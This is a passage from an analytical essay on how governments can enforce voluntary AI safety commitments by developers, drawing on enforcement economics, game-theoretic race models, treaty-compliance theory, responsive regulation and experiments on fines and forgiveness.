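The scheme also depends heavily on the regulator's knowledge of its firms. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's results do not necessarily hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. In the example, a firm whose compliance costs 6 instead of 5 breaches in both groups. A firm whose compliance costs only 1 would always comply in a single group with an expected fine of 3, but it complies only half the time under the two-group scheme because a breach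 in the lenient group costs it so little. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

Firms in Harrington's model cannot leave, which matters even more for voluntary commitments. In the example, the present value of a firm's expected future costs is 22.5 in the lenient group and 27.5 in the strict group. If leaving costs 25 in total, the firm stays while it is in the lenient group but quits as soon as the regulator moves it to the strict group, so the threat of stricter treatment fails when the regulator carries it out.

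The scheme therefore needs a strict group that firms cannot escape. The European Union comes fairly close, because a company that leaves the EU's AI code is still subject to the AI Act, which puts it in something like the strict group. The White House Accord has no equivalent. If an American official asked a careless signatory for more frequent audits, the signatory could refuse and leave.

### Tolerating one breach to secure compliance elsewhere

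Heyes and Rickman offered what they called regulatory dealing as another explanation of the same puzzle. The agency tolerates breaches in some contexts in exchange for more compliance in others.

Suppose a signatory firm has two duties. Giving outside testers early access to its models costs it 4, and publishing full safety reports costs it 7. The expected sanction for breaching each duty is 3. If the regulator enforces each duty separately, the firm breaches both and expects to pay 6. The regulator can instead offer to overlook the missing reports as long as the testers get their access. The firm accepts because this costs it 4 rather than 6, and the regulator gets one duty fulfilled instead of none.

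The firm's option to leave makes such a bargain more attractive. If the firm would lose 8 by leaving, it will never fulfil both duties, because together they cost 11. If the regulator kept raising sanctions to force it to fulfil both, the firm would leave. Under the bargain, the regulator asks only for the part that the firm would rather fulfil than leave.

But the bargain works only within a fairly narrow range of costs. If early access cost the firm 2, it would provide access anyway to avoid an expected sanction of 3, and the regulator would gain nothing by excusing the missing reports. If access cost more than 6, the firm would refuse and risk both sanctions. If the reports cost less than 3, the firm would have filed them under ordinary enforcement, so the regulator would only be giving up the reports to get access. The regulator might not notice any of these mistakes, because firms have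 a strong incentive to exaggerate their costs.

A regulator that tolerates missed reports in exchange for access has to be able to check that the firm provides it, or it ends up tolerating two breaches. If the regulator keeps the bargain secret, other firms see only an unpunished breach and may conclude that they can skip their reports too. If it announces the bargain, they may neglect some duties on purpose so that they have something to trade. The bargain also fails if the tolerated breach is the dangerous one, as when a regulator ignores poor security around model weights in return for careful paperwork.

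Regulatory dealing, in which an agency tolerates a breach as part of a bargain, is hard to distinguish from neglect because both leave the breach unpunished. Better compliance by the same firm elsewhere is evidence of a bargain, and a regulator that claims to be bargaining should be able to show that improvement.

### Forgiving accidents

Becker, Harrington, and Heyes and Rickman all model firms that choose to breach. Some breaches are accidents, though, and a regulator often can't tell which. Game theorists have studied this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

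The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and this continues until another accident ends it. The textbook Frozen Evolution adds that misreading cooperation as betrayal has the same result.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992) favours a more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat. It always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability q. The strategy should be as forgiving as possible without making defection profitable. The formula for q is

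q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

where T is what a player gets by defecting alone, R what each gets when both cooperate, P what each gets when both defect, and S what a player gets by cooperating alone.

The first term deters occasional cheating. A player who defects once gains T − R, which is 2 points here. If the player cooperates in the next round, it faces retaliation with probability 1 − q and then loses R − S, or 3 points. Cheating brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. The second term deters permanent defection. A player who always defects gets 5 points when the other forgives and 1 when it retaliates, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as q is at most 1/2. The strategy uses the lower limit, so it forgives one defection in three. (Frozen Evolution gives the figure as 30%.) When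 two generous players meet, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives.

A regulator and a developer aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, so the figure of one third doesn't apply directly to them. The more useful point is that the safe level of forgiveness falls as the gain from a breach rises. If defecting alone earned 4 points instead of 5, the formula would allow a player to forgive two defections in three, and if it earned 5.5, only one in six. A regulator can be fairly lenient about a late report that saves the developer a few days' work, but should forgive much less when skipping a test gets a product to market months before its rivals.

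Forgiveness must also be unpredictable. If a regulator announced that it would overlook every third breach, companies would save their deliberate breaches for the third time. Public authorities can't easily decide cases by lottery, but unlike the players in the model, they can investigate. A regulator that forgives only when the evidence points to an accident can forgive more often, because a company planning a breach would also have to fake that evidence. An escape clause works similarly, but states in advance which breaches are excusable.

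Past conduct is another source of evidence. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) models a prisoner's dilemma in which the penalty grows with a player's repeated defections. It draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, which include graduated sanctions. Old defections can fade from the record, so a player can recover from a first mistake. This seems easier to defend in public than a lottery, although a company could still exploit it by committing one valuable breach and then behaving well until that breach faded from its record.

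All these strategies depend on a next round in which the players can restore cooperation, so they don't help with a mistake that ends the game.

### Punishment, reward and commitment in an AI race

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and Francisco Santos have studied sanctions in a model of AI competition. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies of others who are doing well. Two teams race to dominate a market, and in every round each team develops either safely or unsafely. Safe development is slower and costs more. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but a winner that developed unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

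Most of their calculations use an unsafe speed of 1.5 times the safe speed, a race of 100 steps and a prize of 10,000. The teams also share an income of 4 per round, and safety costs 1 per round. These numbers produce three zones:

- If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, two unsafe teams do better on average than two safe ones, because they reach the prize sooner.
- If the risk is between about 33% and 78%, both teams would do better if both were safe. But an unsafe team beats a safe one to the whole prize, so unsafe development spreads anyway.
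- If the risk is above about 78%, safe development wins without any help.

For an unsafe speed of s, the boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Intervention is needed only in the middle zone, between these two values. Tit-for-tat doesn't help there, because a team that starts safely has already fallen behind by the time it copies its rival.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model safe teams that can punish or reward others. A punisher slows down a team that has just behaved unsafely, but also slows itself somewhat. In practice, punishment might mean refusing to work with a rival or reporting its misconduct. Punishment reduced unsafe development in the middle zone even when it slowed the punisher as much as the offender. But when it slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also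 led to what the researchers call over-regulation, suppressing unsafe development in the low-risk zone, where everyone would have been better off taking the risk.

Rewards, which speed up safe teams, didn't have this drawback. They worked only if the recipient gained more than the giver lost, and they were usually weaker than punishment. Teams that gave rewards remained rare, because a safe team does better by accepting rewards without giving any. The researchers concluded that rewards are the wiser choice while nobody knows how large the risk is, and that punishment is stronger once the risk is clearly high.

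*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams choose whether to promise safety. Before the race, two teams can agree to develop safely, and the agreement holds only if both accept it. A team that refuses may develop unsafely without punishment. A team that accepts and then cheats can be slowed down, either by the other team or by an outside institution. When the risk was low, teams that refused the agreement and developed unsafely dominated. At moderate risk, teams that promised safety, kept the promise and punished cheats did best, and at high risk, teams that developed safely without promising anything did. Letting teams refuse avoided over-regulation, while sanctions on broken promises still reduced unsafe development where it did harm.

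This supports sanctioning breaches of voluntary commitments, and the same pattern held when the researchers varied how readily teams copy success. Cheats appeared when punishment was not very efficient. But a team in the model can opt out only before it makes its promise. Once it has cheated, it can't escape punishment by withdrawing, so V + L doesn't limit the sanction. The modelled commitment is voluntary to enter but binding afterwards, which makes it much stricter than most promises AI developers have made.

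Refusing a safety agreement also puts a team at a disadvantage in the model, because a rival that wants an agreement but can't get one develops unsafely and therefore faster. In real life this would be a dangerous way to discourage exit, because if one company were careless, all the others would be careless too.

Later models add people outside the race. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators choose between enforcement and leniency, and users who know a regulator's reputation can decide whether to trust the AI systems it oversees. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that effective regulation and safe development require users to base their trust in developers on the regulators' effectiveness, and adds commentators who can report on developers or regulators. A lenient regulator can then hurt the developers it meant to help, because users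 who learn of the leniency stop trusting their products. However, governments often deal with breaches in private, so users may not find out. *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticizes such models for mostly treating trust as a single decision to adopt a product, when users revise their trust as they gain experience.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), the most direct successor to the earlier work, models a shorter race of nine rounds on average, in which the risk of a setback grows with the share of rounds in which a team was unsafe. When the maximum risk was 10%, always being unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safely and then copy the rival. Contrary to the earlier conclusion, copying can therefore sustain safe development, perhaps because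 the prize is smaller relative to the income from each round and the risk builds up gradually. However, the model matched the behaviour of the people in the experiment only when it included so much random choice that no strategy clearly dominated.

Other researchers have had language models play developers. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), choices varied with the model and its assigned persona, and the researchers describe their findings as exploratory. Such games are a weak basis for predicting companies' behaviour.

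### When one developer's disaster harms them all

In the models of Han and his colleagues, a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk. In two economic models from autumn 2026, a disaster instead ends every developer's profits, which is closer to the danger that the safety frameworks are meant to address.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and more likely the further ahead it gets. With no enforcer, each firm watches its rival and protects its own profits.

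Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let d be the growth rate of each firm's profits when both advance at top speed. If both firms hold development to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)d. Both gain from this restraint if racing would bring a disaster rate at least that high. For example, if g is one half and d is 20% a year, they gain if the disaster rate from racing is at least 10% a year. Even then, each may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh found that, of these two outcomes, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high.

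This model has a sanction too, since a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to follow. The sanction works less well if firms can keep new capabilities secret until release, because a firm that speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes. Detection again limits what a sanction can do, even though no regulator is involved. The results apply to two firms that can see each other's released products, and it isn't obvious that they would extend to six firms or to a newcomer that nobody is watching.

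Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In his illustrative calculation, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule limiting the computing power each may use for research would extend this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. If only one developer followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only partly, and much of the benefit would be lost.

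Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. He also set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to race at the assumed speed, which partly assumes the conclusion that competition matters a great deal. Competition accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two methods of calculation. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the developers choose the assumed speed.

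Gan applied the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. He concluded that the Accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain just as much from going faster. In the model, requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. On these assumptions, a developer that left the Accord would reduce the amount of safety work but would not escape any speed limit, so the government could sanction a breach without risking much. It would be far more serious if a developer left a binding speed limit, because the others would then have a reason to speed up too.

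## Legal and political theories of enforcing soft law

Most of these models treat a breach as a calculated choice. Scholars of international law have long disagreed about whether breaches are usually calculated. Their evidence comes mainly from treaties, which are legally binding, unlike voluntary AI commitments. But few treaties have a court or police force that can compel a government to obey, so when one government falls short, the others face much the same choice between sanctions and tolerance.

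### Why parties break agreements

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments generally try to keep their treaties. They admit that nobody can prove this, because nobody can measure compliance across all treaties, but they think the same is true of the view that governments break treaties whenever it benefits them. Their assumption is at least plausible, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider it each time, and most feel some duty to obey the law.

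If so, deliberate violations are rare and most apparent breaches have other causes. One is ambiguity. In the 1980s the US Defense Department tested parts of a space-based missile defence, which a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted. Its lawyers checked each test against detailed rules of their own and found that it complied. But the rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on that basis. Another cause is incapacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. The last cause is delay. A country may need years to change its industry, and anyone who checks too early will find it in breach.

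Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend technical and financial help, more openness about what each party is doing, and better ways to settle disputes about what a treaty's terms mean. They also accept a good deal of non-compliance, because a treaty can survive many small breaches if they don't threaten its main purpose. American police, for example, rarely stop a driver who is slightly over the speed limit, but the limit still keeps speeds down.

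Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call this view the managerial school and argue that it misreads the good record of compliance with treaties. Governments tend to sign treaties they can keep without much effort. A better measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes parties depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it.

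They illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. Sustaining a 5% tariff cut requires a punishment of two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The cheating country must also lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, which may be more or less than the harm it caused.

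History gives this argument some support. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the early cuts under the Montreal Protocol came before governments had ratified it. When governments made deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made it much easier to punish violations. Downs and colleagues admit that some later arms treaties required large cuts without enforcement provisions, though they suspect the collapse of the Soviet Union made those cuts easier. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

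Both schools claim the same success in reducing oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where compliance was hard to check, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since inspectors could now detect nearly every breach and the penalty was large enough to matter. Operators also couldn't avoid enforcement, because a tanker is useless if it can't enter ports.

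The audits of AI developers fit the enforcement school's argument better. The White House signatories all kept the easy promise to describe what their models can do, while several developers left out or rewrote the harder promise to halt development. But this pattern covers only a few promises, and some of the poor scores may have other causes. For example, no company may currently be able to protect model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service.

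### Telling incapacity from unwillingness

A sanction can't make a developer do something it is unable to do, while help is wasted on one that is able but unwilling. One way to tell inability from unwillingness is to look at which parties breach. The countries that failed to report under the Montreal Protocol were mostly poor, which suggests inability. The worst violators of several fishing agreements were rich countries that could have monitored their fleets. By this test, inability is a poor explanation for Mistral's and Z.ai's failure to publish a safety framework. Both can train advanced models, and Cohere, which is much smaller than Google or Microsoft, published one.

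Offering help can also help show whether a developer was unable or unwilling to keep a commitment. If a developer says it can't run a certain test, a government institute can offer to run it. A developer that accepts probably did lack the ability, while one that refuses needs another explanation, which may be a fair one, such as protecting trade secrets. Secrecy about a breach suggests unwillingness, because a party that can't meet a deadline has good reason to say so early and ask for more time. Between the world wars, Italy and Japan each built a cruiser 20% larger than they had announced under a naval treaty, which is hard to blame on confusion or a lack of skill.

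Sometimes none of the innocent explanations for noncompliance fits. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave its parties enough time to comply, and countries with greater political capacity complied no better than the others.

A company's capacity to keep its commitments is also partly a choice. A company that hires hundreds of engineers to build models and three people to secure them may be unable to keep its security promises, but only because of how it spent its money. Incapacity is a reasonable excuse for the first missed deadline, but it becomes weaker each time the company could have hired more security staff and didn't.

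Chayes and Chayes suggest another test, which is to keep asking for reasons. The responder answers each excuse by clarifying the rule, offering help or allowing more time. A party acting in good faith will eventually comply, while one acting in bad faith will run out of excuses. Their main example is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

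However, the United States also made progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving the radar dispute, so the case shows persuasion working alongside leverage. The Soviet Union had earlier built radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, arguably still on the edge of the country, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this tolerance encouraged the Soviet Union to build the next one much further inland. If they were right, the United States would have done better to object to the doubtful cases, even if it wasn't prepared to punish them.

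### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose a way to combine persuasion with sanctions when the regulator doesn't yet know why a firm has breached. The regulator begins with persuasion, becomes tougher if the breach continues, and returns to persuasion once the firm has corrected it. They draw this as a pyramid, with the most frequent response at the bottom. Their example rises from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension and finally permanent loss of the firm's licence.

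Their case for starting gently rests on Braithwaite's research on mines, drug companies and nursing homes, which found that many managers cared about doing the right thing as well as about profit. If a regulator treats these managers as crooks from the start, they feel insulted and stop cooperating. But if it only persuades, managers who care mainly about money will take advantage of it. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. Much of a sanction's value therefore lies in reassuring firms that already comply that evaders will be punished.

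Persuasion also works better when the regulator has a severe sanction in reserve. Without one, a firm can accept each warning and negotiate for months while saving money by not complying. If the firm knows that the response will become harsher, it has a reason to comply sooner. The regulator needs moderate sanctions as well. Television stations know that an agency whose only power is to close them will almost never do so, because closure is out of proportion to most offences.

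Ayres and Braithwaite predict that a regulator with a more severe final sanction is less likely to need any sanction. They cite a survey of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks. But the survey could not measure how well those agencies achieved their aims, so the prediction was still a conjecture. Some agencies may have rarely used their powers because the firms they regulated were well behaved, or because the agencies were too friendly with those firms.

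A government could respond to a late safety framework in the same order, first with a telephone call, then with public criticism, and then by withdrawing benefits, stopping as soon as a proper framework appeared. In Europe, fines under the AI Act could come last. The White House Accord has no such sanction, and if the government added one, signatories, unlike nursing homes, could leave without closing.

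Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a pyramid for a whole industry, which starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed rules and automatic punishment. They place "enforced self-regulation" between the two. Each firm writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state punishes violations if the firm's own enforcement fails. California's SB 53 resembles this. However, a developer that writes weak rules can easily comply with them, so the approval stage matters a great deal.

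### Objections and survey tests

Starting with persuasion makes little sense if the regulator will meet the firm only once, because a firm that cares only about profit will breach if it expects no later penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this but argue that punishing every minor offender would cost too much and that some would correct their breaches voluntarily. The objection matters less for large AI developers, which deal with the same governments year after year, than for a small company that releases one dangerous model and then closes.

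Politics can also prevent a government from using its most severe sanction. A government may have the legal power to stop a developer's work, but nobody will expect it to do so if it regards the company as vital to the economy or to competition with China. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend more sanctions of intermediate severity, so that the regulator always has one it can realistically use. They also discuss bluffing, since firms may believe that a regulator is more powerful than it is. British water pollution inspectors, for example, used to talk up the humiliation of a court appearance because the fines were tiny. Bluffing seems unlikely to work for long against AI companies, whose lawyers can check what powers the regulator has.

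A more serious problem is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Responsive regulation depends on long, friendly relationships between officials and companies, and capture develops in the same conditions. An official who gives a company one more chance may be applying the theory or doing a favour. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation, so that someone outside the relationship can object. For AI commitments, that would require governments to show these groups the terms of an agreement and the evidence of a breach. The federal framework for reviewing advanced models is secret, which keeps this information from them.

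Inspectors also find the theory hard to apply. For *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) observed, interviewed and surveyed inspectors. The inspectors treated comparable cases differently and could not always use the approach they thought best. Businesses also tended to see them as more coercive than they meant to be. This complicates a strategy that relies on signals, because a firm may take friendly advice as a threat.

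Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, point out that researchers had rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole, and that it can be understood in two ways. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator matches its response to the firm's conduct. The "restorative justice" version puts more weight on dialogue and repairing the harm. A regulator could do well at one and badly at the other, so researchers have to specify which version they are testing.

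Parker and Nielsen also studied how businesses saw Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC. Businesses that saw it as a threat managed their compliance somewhat differently. Those that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it. This supports the theory, but only a minority of businesses thought the regulator behaved responsively at all. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a business that already complies is likely to have pleasant dealings with the regulator and to think it fair.

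Rechtschaffen (2000) criticizes cooperative enforcement of American environmental law because he concludes that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. He would still give firms more help and require them to disclose more, so he differs from Ayres and Braithwaite mainly on how prominent the threat of punishment should be.

### Why governments choose soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) gives several reasons why governments so often ask for promises with no penalty, even if deep promises need enforcement. Soft law is quicker to negotiate, leaves governments more freedom, and makes it easier for parties that disagree to compromise. It also suits problems that are not yet well understood, because the parties can revise their promises as they learn. These reasons all apply to AI. For example, a binding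 rule written in 2023 might have required tests that were useless two years later.

Soft law can also be a first step toward stricter rules. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer required little beyond cooperation in research. Two years later, as the science became clearer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them by that date. The early steps were shallow, as Downs and colleagues would point out, but governments might not have reached the later ones if they had insisted on a ban from the start.

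Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer's *International Soft Law* (2010) gives another reason for states to prefer soft law. Sanctions between states often hurt both sides, as when a country blocks trade that it also benefits from. A binding agreement may prevent some breaches, but sanctions add to the damage from those that still happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach does harm of 10 and that a binding agreement lowers its probability from 50% to 30%. The expected loss under soft law is 5. If the sanction destroys another 8 per breach, the expected loss under the binding agreement is 0.3 × 18, or 5.4, so soft law is slightly better. If the sanction destroys only 5, the expected loss is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5, and the binding agreement is better. A fine does less of this damage than a ban on cooperation because most of the money is transferred rather than lost. This is a reason to prefer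 fines to cutting a developer off from government testing, which would also leave the government knowing less.

Soft law for AI has usually lacked enforcement. *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, 2021) counted 634 programmes published up to 2019. Only about 30% mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them, and those mechanisms may not have been used. The programmes included many statements of principle by governments, companies and non-profits, so the figure is a historical baseline and not a fair comparison for today's safety commitments.

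### The threat of legislation

A promise with no penalty of its own can still hold if the alternative is a law. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli (1998) model a regulator that offers a firm a voluntary agreement, knowing that the legislature may impose a binding rule if they fail to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law would cost the firm 10 and has a 40% chance of passing. The firm will then accept any agreement that costs it up to 4. If the chance falls to 10%, it will accept only up to 1. The firm therefore commits to less when the law is less likely to pass. How much of the possible improvement the public gets also depends on who has more bargaining power.

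That explains why a firm signs, but not whether it keeps the promise. After the signing, legislators may turn to other problems, and the threat that produced the agreement fades. The threat also falls on the whole industry. Suppose a breach by one of six signatories raises the chance of the law by five percentage points, which costs that firm 0.5 in expectation and all six together 3. If the breach saves the firm 1, it will breach, even though the group loses three times as much as the firm saves.

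When one firm's breach could bring harsher regulation on all of them, the other firms have a reason to discipline it. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that industry associations sometimes press their members to comply for this reason. Antitrust law limits how far AI developers can press one another. A government can also target the threat by proposing a law whose strictest duties apply only to firms that have breached or refused to sign. Publicising breaches helps maintain the threat, because legislators are unlikely to act on failures they have never heard of. Quietly overlooking a breach therefore also weakens the pressure on other signatories to comply.

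### Permission to breach at a price

Some agreements plan for breaches in advance. Downs and colleagues, drawing on Downs and Rocke (1995), explain why governments often set only moderate penalties for breaking trade agreements. Political leaders know they will sometimes face heavy pressure to protect an industry, but not when. They therefore prefer a penalty high enough to prevent constant breaches but low enough to allow one in an emergency. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) makes a similar case for escape clauses, which let a party suspend a promise temporarily. These clauses make agreements easier to reach and more likely to last, but only if a party must give something up to use them.

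Suppose keeping a promise normally costs a firm 2 a year but occasionally costs 9, and leaving the agreement costs 8. Under a rigid agreement with heavy fines, the firm leaves in the first bad year. If it can instead pay 5 to be excused for that year, it pays and stays. If the price were only 1, the firm would pay every year and never comply. The price therefore has to be between 2 and 8.

This kind of planned tolerance avoids much of the harm of silent tolerance. The other signatories know that the firm accepted a penalty, so they don't conclude that the promise is empty, and the firm has to declare its breach. The penalty need not be financial. For example, a developer that missed a testing deadline could accept an outside auditor for six months or delay a release.

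AI commitments mostly include escape clauses without penalties for using them. OpenAI alone decides when to use its exception for rivals' high-risk releases, and it owes nobody compensation when it does. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that changes its approach only has to publish an explanation. A heavier penalty would be reasonable for late reports and missed tests. But an escape clause would have to exclude irreversible breaches, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model, however heavy the penalty.

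## Experiments on punishment, forgiveness and inspection

Experimenters can compare people who face a sanction with similar people who do not, which auditors of AI developers cannot do. A sanction that is too small can make breaches more common, as happened when day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late.

### Small fines

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay after closing time. For four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four did not. Gneezy and Rustichini report that significantly more parents came late under the fine. The six centres dropped it after twelve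 weeks, but lateness did not fall.

One explanation is that the fine showed parents that the consequence of being late was small. Before the fine, nobody had told them what would happen, so they may have worried about how a centre would react. Another explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy, and so weakened their feeling that they ought to be on time. Either explanation could account for what happened after the fine ended, because ending it didn't make parents forget that the penalty for lateness had been small.

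This suggests that a token sanction for a broken promise can be worse than none, and that withdrawing it may not undo the damage. But the researchers tested only one level of fine, so a large one might have worked. They also had only weekly averages for each centre, so they couldn't tell whether many parents were occasionally late or a few were late all the time. They designed *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) to collect more detailed data.

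A French city that fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres saw the opposite result after one year. The city had involved parents in a working group and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. This was a natural experiment, so nobody can tell which of these features mattered. Several resemble the responsive regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, in which the regulator gives reasons first and keeps a severe sanction in reserve.

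A small penalty also seems to work better when the people subject to it have agreed to it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld gave people the chance to contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone in a group, including those who contribute nothing. Some groups had no rule requiring contributions, some had a rule with a severe penalty, and some had a rule with a penalty too small to make free-riding unprofitable. The severe penalty stopped free-riding almost completely. The small penalty achieved little when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when the group had voted for it. People who saw their group vote for the rule expected others to obey it, and people who expected that tended to obey it themselves. Groups that vote for a penalty may also be more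 cooperative to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

Tyran and Feld's result is fairly encouraging for voluntary commitments, because signatories have also chosen their rule. But participants in the experiment voted for the penalty along with the rule, whereas AI developers have mostly signed promises with no penalty attached. The effect also depends on each party believing that the others are complying. A government that openly tolerates a breach weakens that belief, which is the main reason to comply when penalties are small.

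A mild official penalty can also make people less willing to enforce a rule on one another. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found that legal sanctions displaced some of this social pressure, but compliance still rose and enforcement cost less overall. If the same holds for AI developers, signatories would complain less about each other's breaches once a government started to impose small penalties, but compliance may still improve at a lower overall cost.

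### When a breach may be an accident

Tolerance is easier to defend when the breach may have been a mistake. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing. In the main treatments, the computer also reversed one choice in eight at random. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's. This put them in much the same position as a government that can't tell whether a developer missed a deadline on purpose.

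Players cooperated in 32% of rounds when the benefit was only 3 points, and in 49–61% when it was larger. With the larger benefits, they were slow to punish. They kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 63–67% of cases, compared with 42% in a treatment with no errors. They were less generous once they had begun to punish. In the same treatments with errors and larger benefits, they returned to cooperation in only 18–33% of the rounds that followed a punishment.

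From the players' choices, the researchers estimated how common each strategy was. They then simulated what each would earn, in points per game, against that mix of opponents:

| Strategy | Defections it lets pass | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | All | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Punish for one round after two defections in a row | Isolated ones | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | **29.67** |
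| Punish for two rounds after two defections in a row | Isolated ones | 1.86 | 8.89 | **14.72** | 29.62 |
| Stop cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds with a defection | Isolated ones | 2.37 | **9.03** | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Tit-for-tat | None | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | None | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
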